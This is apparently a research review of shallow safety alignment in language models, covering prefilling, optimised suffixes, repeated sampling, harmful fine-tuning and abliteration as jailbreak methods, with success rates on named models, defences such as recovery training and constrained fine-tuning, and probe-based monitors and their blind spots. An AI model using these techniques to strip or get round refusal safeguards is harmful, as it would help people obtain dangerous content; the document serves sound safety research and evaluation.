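Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, where k equals 1. Suppose safety training pushes the probability of the first harmful token to 0 and leaves the probability of everything after it at 1. The probability of the whole harmful answer is then 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes any test that simply asks it harmful questions. But anything that raises the first probability gets the harmful answer, because training hasn't reduced the second.

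Prefilling removes the first factor, since the attacker supplies the opening. Qi and colleagues fed the aligned models the first k tokens of the GPT-3.5 answers, and the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as k grew. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reached 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with forty, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found, in a similar test, that success rises with the length of the prefill.

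An optimised suffix raises the first factor through text added to the question. The search that Zou and colleagues introduced minimises the loss L, which measures how unlikely an agreeable opening is. They also considered searching for one particular harmful text, but that would prescribe a single answer where many would do, and the suffix would work for only one request. They considered searching for a single word of agreement too, but a suffix can get that word by changing the subject to something harmless. They settled on an opening that agrees and restates the request, and left the rest of the answer out of the objective. That omission makes sense only if the rest tends to follow by itself, as shallow alignment predicts. *AdvPrefix* (2024) later criticised this objective as misspecified and too restrictive, but its proposed replacement also works by forcing an opening.

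Even repeated sampling fits this view, because a very likely refusal is still not certain. If an answer avoids opening with a refusal with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 2% and 50 attempts, that chance is about 64%. An attack that Qi and colleagues call the decoding parameters exploit uses this by asking the same question under many sampling settings and keeping the most harmful answer. It succeeded on 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

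Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the first factor. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and measured the share of harmful answers after every second update. The share rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training loss sums −log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over the answer's tokens. An aligned model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer almost no probability, so the loss and its gradient are large there. It already predicts the later tokens fairly well, so they contribute less. The first updates therefore mostly change the model's predictions for the opening tokens, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original was highest in the early positions.

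The same reasoning might explain why training on harmless data weakens refusals. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with a stock cheerful phrase, while datasets for summarising or database queries go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large updates at the first tokens, which may disturb the refusal openings. Qi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but the timing supports it. Ten updates on a dataset of database queries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 13.6%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 14.9%.

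### Training a model to turn back

If the second factor is the problem, developers could train the model to lower it. Qi and colleagues built what they call *safety recovery examples*. Each one contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The text is not coherent, since it breaks off in the middle of helping and apologises. That is also why such examples would hardly ever turn up in normal training data. With r for the refusal and x′ and y′ for ordinary requests and answers, training minimises

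α × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

where E stands for the average over the examples. The first term makes a refusal likely even after k harmful tokens. The second keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests as they were. The team set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. Half of the time k was 0, which is a normal refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They couldn't repeat Llama-2's safety training from the start, because its developer, Meta, has not released the data, so they added this training on top of the finished chat model.

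| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
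| Many sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning to adopt an obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a hidden trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The training reduced general ability only slightly. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as the team intended.

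Prefilling almost stopped working, though the test favoured the defence, since the longest test prefill had 40 tokens and the training had covered up to 100. About 19% of suffix attacks still succeeded. That is more than would be expected if a suffix only raised the probability of an agreeable opening, because the model recovered from 95% of forced openings. One likely reason is that a prefill only sets the opening, while a suffix stays in the input and can influence every token the model writes. Zou and colleagues had already shown that a suffix can control more than an opening, when their search made Vicuna reproduce an exact target string in 88 of 100 cases.

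Harmful fine-tuning succeeded less often on the repaired model, but its success rates stayed above 50% for all three versions of the attack. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage than it did to the original model. After training on a summarisation dataset, 2.1% of the repaired model's answers were harmful, compared with 23.4% of the original's. So recovery training makes accidental damage less likely but doesn't stop someone who trains on harmful answers. Newer methods for deeper refusals, such as *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), use the same per-token divergence to show how deep their training reaches.

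### Holding the first tokens in place

Qi and colleagues proposed a separate defence for companies that offer fine-tuning to customers. If fine-tuning does its damage in the first few tokens, the company can restrict how far those tokens move. Let θ stand for the weights during training. Their objective replaces the usual loss with

−Σ (2 / βₜ) × log σ( βₜ × log [ P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ] )

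where the sum runs over positions t and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant βₜ sets how strict the objective is at position t.

The gradient is easier to follow than the loss. At each position it equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ × [ log P_aligned(yₜ | …) − log P_θ(yₜ | …) ] )

At the start of training, the model is identical to the original, so the weight is 1 and learning proceeds as usual. If training then makes a token ten times more likely than it was in the original model, the weight falls to about 0.02 when βₜ is 2, which nearly stops learning at that position, but only to about 0.89 when βₜ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn new content freely while its opening words stayed close to the original.

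On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, from 79.5% to 8.1% after the obedient-identity attack, and from 90.9% to 10.9% after the hidden-trigger attack. Results on Gemma were similar, with no attack above 10%. The Llama model still learned ordinary tasks, scoring 98.5% on database queries against 99.1% with the usual training, although its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

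The team also varied where the constraint applied, and the results are probably the best evidence for their view. When the constraint was equally weak at every position, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 86.2% of the time. When it was equally strong at every position, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 0.5% of the time, but the model could no longer learn mathematics and scored 2.1%. Only the version that was strict on the first five tokens gave both safety and useful learning. However, that version was sensitive to the details of training, and the obedient-identity attack succeeded 69.6% of the time without a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten updates.

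This defence works only if the company runs the training, since someone with a copy of the weights can use the ordinary loss. It has also failed against at least one later attack that uses company-run training. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) describes an attack that fine-tunes a model on harmless examples, which the constraint barely penalises. With the constraint on, the attack still obtained harmful answers from Llama-2-7B 92.11% of the time.

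### Where the attacks come apart

If fine-tuning attacks only removed the refusal opening, an attacked model would be roughly a base model again, and forcing it to begin with a refusal would make it look safe, as it did for the Llama-2 and Gemma base models. Leong, Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *No Two Devils Alike* (2024). They fine-tuned the model in two separate attacks of ten examples each, one with harmful answers and the other with examples that taught it an obedient identity. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of its answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale. The team then made each attacked model begin with a refusal taken from the original model. Even with 50 tokens of refusal, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did with no forced opening. The fine-tuning had changed how the models continued after a refusal,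 as well as how likely they were to refuse.

The two attacks also did different damage inside the model. Leong and colleagues divide refusing into three stages: recognising a harmful request, opening with words of refusal, and completing the refusal. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. In the original model, the probes worked well from about the 14th layer up. After the model was trained on harmful answers, they still worked in the middle layers, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond the 19th. After the identity attack, they worked as well as in the original model. That attack did more harm at the third stage, making the model even less likely to complete a refusal it had begun. A defence that guards only the opening would miss part of what each attack does.

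Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of Course I Can!*, put the same issue in terms of probability. They split the chance of a harmful answer according to whether a refusal comes first:

P(harm) = P(harm | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harm | no refusal) × P(no refusal)

They estimated each part for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by forcing the response to open either way. Their results distinguish attacks that act only on the first tokens from those that also affect later ones.

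| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Opens with a refusal | Harmful answers after a refusal opening | Harmful answers after a different opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87% |
| After two earlier attacks that use harmless data | 13% and 17.3% | 3% and 5% | 86.3% and 87.3% |
| After training on harmful answers | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% |
| After Kazdan and colleagues' own attack | 85.7% | 65% | 87.3% |

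The first two rows match what the single-flaw view predicts. Before any attack, the model gave harmful answers 87% of the time when it didn't begin by refusing, and the earlier harmless-data attacks worked almost entirely by making refusals rarer. Kazdan and colleagues could block those attacks by defending only the first few tokens. When they forced the model to open with a refusal, the attacks' success rates fell from 37–73% to 3–14%. A more practical version, in which the original model writes the first 15 tokens and the fine-tuned model continues, reduced them to 10–17%.

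Their own attack leaves the refusal in place and changes what the model does afterwards. It succeeded 29% to 74% of the time when the model was forced to open with a refusal, and in some cases that defence made it more successful. It also worked on commercial models through their fine-tuning services. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of requests, up from 8.6% before the attack, and Claude 3 Haiku to 72%, up from 1.3%. OpenAI paid the team a bug bounty for the report. Those models are old now, but the result shows that an attack can work without changing the first few words. Plain training on harmful answers also got past a refusal opening, with 78% of answers still harmful. On this evidence, the dependence of refusals on the first few words explains why fine-tuning succeeds so quickly, but not everything that fine-tuning changes.

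Kazdan and colleagues found that a refusal opening stopped nearly all of the harmful answers from the obedient-identity attack, but Leong and colleagues found that it stopped few. They used different models, amounts of training data and judges, and nobody seems to have isolated which of these differences matters. Whether a refusal opening works probably depends on how heavily the attacker trains the model.

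### Refusing and recognising harm

A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of three chat models at two points in the input. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last of the markers that follow the request, they clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse. When the team asked the models whether a given request could cause harm, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not.

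This gives the single-flaw view some support. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful examples, and the signal for harmfulness barely changed even though the models had begun to comply. The result also suggests another reading of Leong and colleagues' probes, which looked at the last token of the whole input. If that position mainly reflects refusal, training on harmful answers may have destroyed the refusal signal there rather than the recognition of harm. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families.

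The view doesn't explain persuasive prompts well. Suffixes and role-play templates generally weakened the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive prompts sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built on this signal caught 91% to 100% of successful suffix attacks in the three models, but only 42% to 75% of successful persuasive ones. Training a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer may not help much if the model doesn't represent the request as harmful.

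The experiments of Qi and colleagues also don't cover every form of tampering. All of their attacks on the weights involve fine-tuning, whereas abliteration removes the refusal direction without any training. Researchers have begun to use "shallow" for safeguards that depend on a few parts of a model, too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and another that bypassed the safeguards through a single neuron. A model's refusals could depend on a few such parts even if they didn't depend on the first few words of its answers.

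### Reasoning models

Whether a reasoning model will refuse can often be predicted before it has had time to reconsider its answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple probe on the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. The probe's signal was weak through most of the input and rose sharply near the end, before the model had written anything.

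The team also cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. This resembles shallow alignment in that an early state settles the outcome. But a fifth of a long chain of reasoning can be hundreds of tokens, and a decision that is detectable before the first word can't depend on that word. In these models, the opening words may reflect a decision the model made while reading the request.

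Other reasoning models have a weak point much later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the refusal signal through the reasoning of models that do badly on safety tests, including two small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The signal dropped abruptly in the last few tokens of the reasoning, just before the final answer. Better-aligned models, such as Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

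## The view that prefilling is a separate attack

Struppek and colleagues accept that shallow safety training helps prefilling to work, but they regard prefilling as a distinct attack that developers of open-weight models should test for and defend against separately. The three researchers, all at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, released their study in February 2026, and the machine learning conference ICML lists it in its 2026 programme. They argue that developers who release a model's weights can't count on external filters. Researchers have mostly tested the refusals of such models with jailbreak prompts or changes to the weights, and a model could do well on those tests and still fail against a prefill.

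They also argue that researchers have neglected the attack. After Vega and colleagues described it in 2023, others tried prefills written by a second model, or combined prefills with optimised suffixes, but most of them tested only a few models and one or two kinds of prefill. Kuo and colleagues similarly complain that safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning had not been systematically tested against prefilling. The criticism is fair about the scale of testing, but less fair if it means that researchers had overlooked the problem. Qi and colleagues measured prefills of several lengths in 2024, and *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports that Anthropic already lists susceptibility to prefills among the things it evaluates in Claude Haiku 4.5.

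### 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models

Struppek and colleagues devised 23 kinds of prefill, most of them new. All 23 are *model-agnostic*, meaning they don't imitate any particular model's habits. An uncensored model wrote 20 of them, and short programs made the other three by scrambling or disguising text. With five variants of each kind, there were 115 prefills per request and 20,585 answers per model on ClearHarm. The team repeated the experiment on StrongREJECT, whose 313 requests also cover disinformation, hate and non-violent crime. The 50 models came from six providers: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Meta (Llama), OpenAI (GPT-OSS), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

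The two judges were Qwen3Guard, which gave a yes or no, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which gave a rating of up to 5. A success needed a rating of at least 4, which the scoring guide describes as strong, actionable guidance.

The study reports two success rates, and they answer different questions. Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant v of strategy a succeeds on request r, and 0 if it fails. The rate for the best single strategy is

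ASR_best = maxₐ (1 / |R|) × Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

and the rate for an attacker who tries everything is

ASR_any = (1 / |R|) × Σᵣ maxₐ,ᵥ S(r, a, v)

Suppose there are two requests, and one strategy works only on the first while another works only on the second. ASR_best is then 50% and ASR_any is 100%. Both are best-of-N scores, with N equal to 5 for ASR_best and 115 for ASR_any. The team used the 115 plain tries per request as the baseline for ASR_any and split them into 23 groups of five to get the baseline for ASR_best.

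| Model | Best group of 5 tries, no prefill | Best single strategy | 115 tries, no prefill | All 23 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning stage skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
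| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

These are the ClearHarm results for the six large models that Struppek and colleagues feature. They list Qwen3-Next Instruct among the models above 90% for the best strategy, but their table gives 87.2%. Kimi K2 Thinking is probably the clearest case. It refused almost all of 115 plain requests, but one kind of prefill broke its safeguards on nine requests out of ten. Results on StrongREJECT were similar, with success rates between 80% and 97% for the same six models when all the strategies were available.

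Prefilling made much less difference to some of the other models, because they were already giving harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced at least one harmful answer to 93.3% of requests in 115 plain tries, so the full set of prefills added only five points. The gap was wider with five tries, at 67.0% without a prefill and 93.3% with the best strategy. So the finding that every model is vulnerable to prefills is true, but for the older Llama models and the small versions of DeepSeek-R1 a patient attacker hardly needs them. One later group has built this into its measure. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which reuses the 23 strategies and the ClearHarm requests to train and test a defence, scores a prefill by

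P(comply | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ) − P(comply | x)

where the second term is the chance that the model complies with the plain request. The same subtraction on the last two columns of the table gives 16 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 75 for Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reverses their order. DeepSeek-R1 is the less safe model of the two, but Qwen3-Next Thinking is the one that prefilling changes most.

### Which prefills worked, and whether size helped

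Averaged over the six models, the three most effective strategies succeeded on 73.7%, 67.5% and 67.3% of requests. One imitated official system text, another referred to invented scholarly sources, and the third started the text as though an answer had already begun. The weakest strategies disrupted the text, for example by reversing it or scattering distracting characters through it.

A prefill that stated a general willingness to help succeeded only 19.6% of the time, while one that also named the topic of the request reached 47.1%. Naming the topic may work better because it leaves the model less room to change the subject, which is why Zou and colleagues aimed their suffixes at an opening that restates the request. Anyone who tests a model with a single generic prefill will therefore probably underestimate the risk. Vulnerability also differed between models. One strategy worked well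 on GPT-OSS and Kimi K2 Thinking in particular, and a defence tuned to the prefills that break one model may miss those that break another.

Larger models were no safer against prefilling. With all the strategies available, success was 96.6% on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 97.2% on the 405-billion Llama 3.1, and it ranged from 95.0% to 99.4% across the DeepSeek-R1 family. In one family, the reasoning version of Qwen3-2507, larger models were easier to break. Small differences between models don't show up when every rate is close to 100%, so plain requests are more informative. In five tries without a prefill, the smallest Llama gave a harmful answer to 64.2% of requests and the largest to 23.5%. With the best single prefill strategy, the rates were 87.2% and 91.1%. The largest Llama was better at refusing plain requests, but a prefill removed that advantage. Struppek and colleagues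 infer that vulnerability depends more on training data and alignment than on size. Greater knowledge could also raise the success rates measured on larger models, since a judge that rewards detailed, usable answers will tend to give higher ratings to a model that knows more.

### Reasoning models

With a reasoning model, the attacker can prefill the start of the reasoning, or try to skip the reasoning and prefill the start of the final answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 family, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking often produced harmful reasoning and then refused. In successful attacks on these models, almost all of the harmful content was in the reasoning.

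By contrast, the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS gave harmful content for only 25% of requests with prefills in its reasoning stage, even when the attacker could use all the strategies. It usually wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the attacker skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the rate rose to at least 99% for both sizes of GPT-OSS. Skipping the reasoning without any prefill raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer over 115 tries from 0.6% to 29.6%. The model's resistance seems to depend a good deal on being able to review the request before answering.

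An attacker can also imitate that review. The team looked at how GPT-OSS reasons about borderline requests and wrote a prefill in the same style, with little refinement. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests with the reasoning stage in place, and the answers were longer and the model kept more of its ability than when the attack skipped the reasoning. A prefill written for Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 54.8%, against 32.4% for the best general one, and 83.8% when the reasoning also ended early. Low success rates should therefore be read with caution, since a model that resists a fixed list of prefills may fail against one tailored to it with little work.

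Struppek and colleagues count harmful reasoning as a success even when a refusal follows, because when they read through such answers, the harmful part was typically well organised, often as numbered steps or working code. They therefore instructed GPT-OSS-Safeguard that a warning or refusal doesn't cancel harmful information elsewhere in the same response. Other work suggests that the reasoning is a weak point. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning, describes reasoning traces as under looser safety constraints than final answers, because developers mostly train on final answers.

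A critic could answer that the final answer is the model's actual response and that many services never show users the reasoning. Ri and colleagues use only the final answer to label each response as refusal or compliance. Under that rule, many of the successes on DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 Thinking would count as refusals. The choice also affects the baselines. DeepSeek-R1's harmful rate over 115 plain requests was 83.2% with reasoning and 14.0% without it, so much of what the judges counted as harmful was probably in its reasoning and not in its answers.

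The automated judges are another reason for caution. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 models that people use as safety judges and found that they had more trouble assessing reasoning traces than requests or final answers. The results for Qwen3-Next Thinking fit this. The best strategy succeeded on 87.7% of requests according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 97.2% according to Qwen3Guard, but on only 32.4% when both judges had to count the same answer as a success. For the Instruct version, which doesn't have a separate reasoning stage, the figures were 88.8%, 99.4% and 87.2%. Struppek and colleagues describe the Thinking version as more robust to general prefills, but a large part of the difference comes from the judges disagreeing about individual answers. A human reading of a few hundred of these answers would help to settle whether the model is harder to break or its reasoning is harder to score.

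The critic's objection is weak when a model runs on the attacker's own computer, because the attacker sees every token and can use instructions in the reasoning as easily as those in the answer. The objection is much stronger for a service that displays only final answers, where the same rates would overstate the danger.

### The limits of the study

The researchers mostly tested general harmful questions that take little reasoning, and didn't test specialised technical ones. They expect prefilling to work on those too, but say that success and quality may differ. They used automated judges, and when they checked some verdicts by hand, they found a small number of errors in both directions, which didn't seem to change the overall pattern. They didn't check whether the answers were accurate because that would take sensitive expert knowledge.

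ASR_any also counts a request as broken if any one of 115 answers is good enough, but a real attacker would have to know which one. An unskilled attacker may choose a bad answer, and anyone expert enough to recognise the accurate one needs the model less. ASR_best, which allows five tries with one strategy, is closer to what an unskilled person could use, though it assumes they already know which strategy suits the model. However, the 23 strategies were not optimised against any model, and the custom prefills show that a more determined attacker could do better than the general ones.

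Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilled models with abliterated ones and found roughly equal success rates, although the quality of the answers varied by model.

### Later models and independent tests

Brůna and colleagues published an independent test in September 2026. They used 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests from Zou and colleagues, to test three reasoning models: the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026, and the hosted Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried each type of attack only once per request, so their figures are lower than best-of-115 scores would be.

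| Attack | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prefill | 19% | 78% | 1% |
| Prefill that names the topic | 56% | 83% | 1% |
| Inserted reasoning, no prefill in the answer | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

The advantage of naming the topic appeared again and was large on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Brůna and colleagues also inserted a whole chain of harmful reasoning, and the models still refused. This only appears to contradict the earlier study, because they removed the inserted text before judging, so harmful content in the reasoning counted only if the model added to it. In both studies, compromised reasoning often did not lead to a harmful final answer. Inserted reasoning did help when combined with a prefill in the answer, raising success to as much as 99%.

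One weakness of the test is that DeepSeek V4 Flash was both a target and the judge. One author rescored 100 of its answers by hand and matched its scores in 92% of cases. This is reassuring for that model, but the check covered only one type of attack.

Claude Haiku 4.5's result suggests that resistance to simple prefills is achievable, but it doesn't show how. The model may be better at refusing in the middle of an answer, or it may notice that the opening isn't its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models notice, using questions on which a model has a stable preference and inserting an answer that goes against it. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases and never flagged an unaltered answer. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning the insertion. A mismatch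 in style mainly affected whether the model flagged the text, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. The study used harmless preferences because a model may refuse to continue a harmful text simply because it is harmful, whether or not it notices the insertion.

A model's ability to notice a prefill could become a defence, but it also makes prefill tests harder to interpret. If a model notices the inserted text, its behaviour may reflect that rather than how well its refusals hold up in general. A low attack success rate would then show that the model resists the prefills tested, but it would be weak evidence that the model resists others.

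Another FAR.AI test gives the best reason to doubt that prefilling deserves special priority. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026, *Security Stress Test*) used DeepSeek's own API to send the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks.

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success rate | Attacker's time | Access needed |
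|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | About 15 minutes | User's message |
| Jailbreak that claims special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | User's message and system prompt |
| Prefill | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer |

The prefill took ten times as long as the public jailbreak, needed the most access and worked no better. The times would be closer if a ready-made prefill were in circulation, because the team had to design the prefill but could reuse someone else's jailbreak. Even so, an attacker facing this model had no need to prefill. The two studies are compatible, because an attack can be distinct and effective without being the easiest. Blocking prefills alone would therefore have done little to protect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and fixing its response to the public jailbreak would have left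 the prefill working.

### Where a prefill acts inside the model

The strongest argument for treating prefilling as separate is that a prefill, unlike a jailbreak prompt, can't change what the model computes while reading the request. The model's internal state at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A jailbreak prompt is part of the request, whereas a prefill comes after it.

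In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, trained probes to read from a model's state at the last token of a request whether the request was harmful. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a one-line prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for harmless requests. The pattern held in four small models from three families, and refusals also fell from 100% to 15% in a model with 14 billion parameters. As Kwon notes, the prefill could not have changed the harm scores, because they were read before it. But the high scores show that the model's state marked these requests as harmful even though the model went on to answer them.

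Kwon then tried to bring the refusals back by adding the harm signal to the model's state while it was answering. Adding it across the first half of a short response, which included the prefill, restored refusals on 42% of requests, compared with 41% for the whole response. Adding it to only the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. A random signal of the same size also restored some refusals, so only part of the effect is specific to harm.

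Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked refusal and harm signals through the prefill in four open-weight models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. Using a tool that relates a model's internal state to words in its vocabulary, they measured at each token how strongly the state pointed towards words of refusal and words for harm, compared with 500 harmless prompts. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level of a harmless conversation, while the harm signal was still above that level. As the model wrote its response, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones. They use this finding in a defence that records the refusal signal just before the prefill and restores it afterwards.

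None of this overturns the idea of shallow safety alignment, and Kwon's own control experiment supports it. In a base model with no safety training, he blocked the early part of the response from attending to the prefill. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. So a prefill works mostly because language models tend to continue a text as it began, and it does not need to switch off any special safety mechanism. On this evidence, prefilling exploits the same weakness as other attacks but intervenes at a different point.

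A monitor that reads the model's state at the end of the request, before any answer begins, would get the same reading with or without a prefill. Filters that screen incoming requests already have this advantage. But Kwon's probe gave unsafe requests an average score of only 0.49 when their wording differed from its training examples, and retraining it on more varied requests made it flag far more harmless ones. Such a monitor would also miss some of the persuasive prompts that lower the harm signal itself, as Zhao and colleagues found.

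## The view that tampering with the model is the strictest test

A model that withstands every prompt and prefill on a test list may fail against one that nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should therefore also change the model's weights or activations, even when the attackers they worry about can't. If tampering doesn't extract dangerous knowledge from a model, someone who can only supply text probably won't extract it either. On this view, a tampering test is more likely to overestimate than underestimate what weaker attackers could achieve.

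### Why a prompt test gives a low estimate

Most safety evaluations search for inputs that draw out harmful answers. The worst answer an evaluator finds is only a lower limit on how harmful the model's answers can be, because a better search might find something worse. The search can never be complete, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe. To address this problem, Che and colleagues borrow an idea from engineering, where builders design for loads several times greater than they expect.

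Their argument has a simple logical core. Let H(m, x) be the harm in model m's answer to input x, and let T be the set of changes an attacker could make to a model M, including no change at all. Then

max over x of H(M, x) ≤ max over t in T and x of H(t(M), x)

The left side is the worst that any prompt could draw out of the original model. The right side can't be smaller, because someone who can tamper with the model can also leave it unchanged and use the same prompt. If the right side is low, the model is safe from prompts, including those nobody has invented.

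Nobody can compute the right side of the inequality. An evaluator runs a handful of tampering attacks, and the best of them might do worse than some clever prompt. The inequality holds for the best possible attacks, but whether it also holds for the attacks people actually run has to be tested.

The case for tampering tests is more direct for open-weight models, since real attackers can tamper with them. Even so, Che and colleagues note that Meta reported no tampering attacks in its pre-release safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

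### What each kind of tampering changes

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model. LoRA, a method that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

An activation perturbation changes the numbers a model computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a prompt writer can only choose from a fixed set of these, one for each token in the vocabulary. A perturbation can move an embedding to a point between those in the set, which no text could produce, or directly change the numbers in a deeper layer, which text affects only indirectly.

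Abliteration is narrower than either. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how little of a model's activity an attacker has to remove. The refusal direction is r = μ − ν, with μ and ν for the average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. With r̂ for the same direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

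h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where h · r̂ measures how far h extends along the direction. For a toy example, suppose that an activation has only two numbers, that r̂ is (1, 0), and that a harmful request produces (3, 4). Removing the direction leaves (0, 4). The number that separated harmful requests from harmless ones is now zero, and the other stays as it was.

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests at first, and their refusal rates fell sharply once the team removed the direction. When the team added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

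The permanent weight edit, which stops every part of the model from writing anything along r̂, is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction at every step, so the two have the same success rates. Unlike fine-tuning on harmful answers, it needs no examples of them. It does have a small drawback. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), removing the direction from seven models lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 3 to 8 points.

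### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues ran their main experiment on *unlearning*, a different safeguard from refusal training. Unlearning tries to remove a piece of knowledge from a model, so that the model cannot provide it even when it complies with a request. The team applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight versions of the model during training with each method. They also included one model released by another group, for a total of 65.

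They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Since it is easy to make a model forget biology by ruining it, they scored each method as

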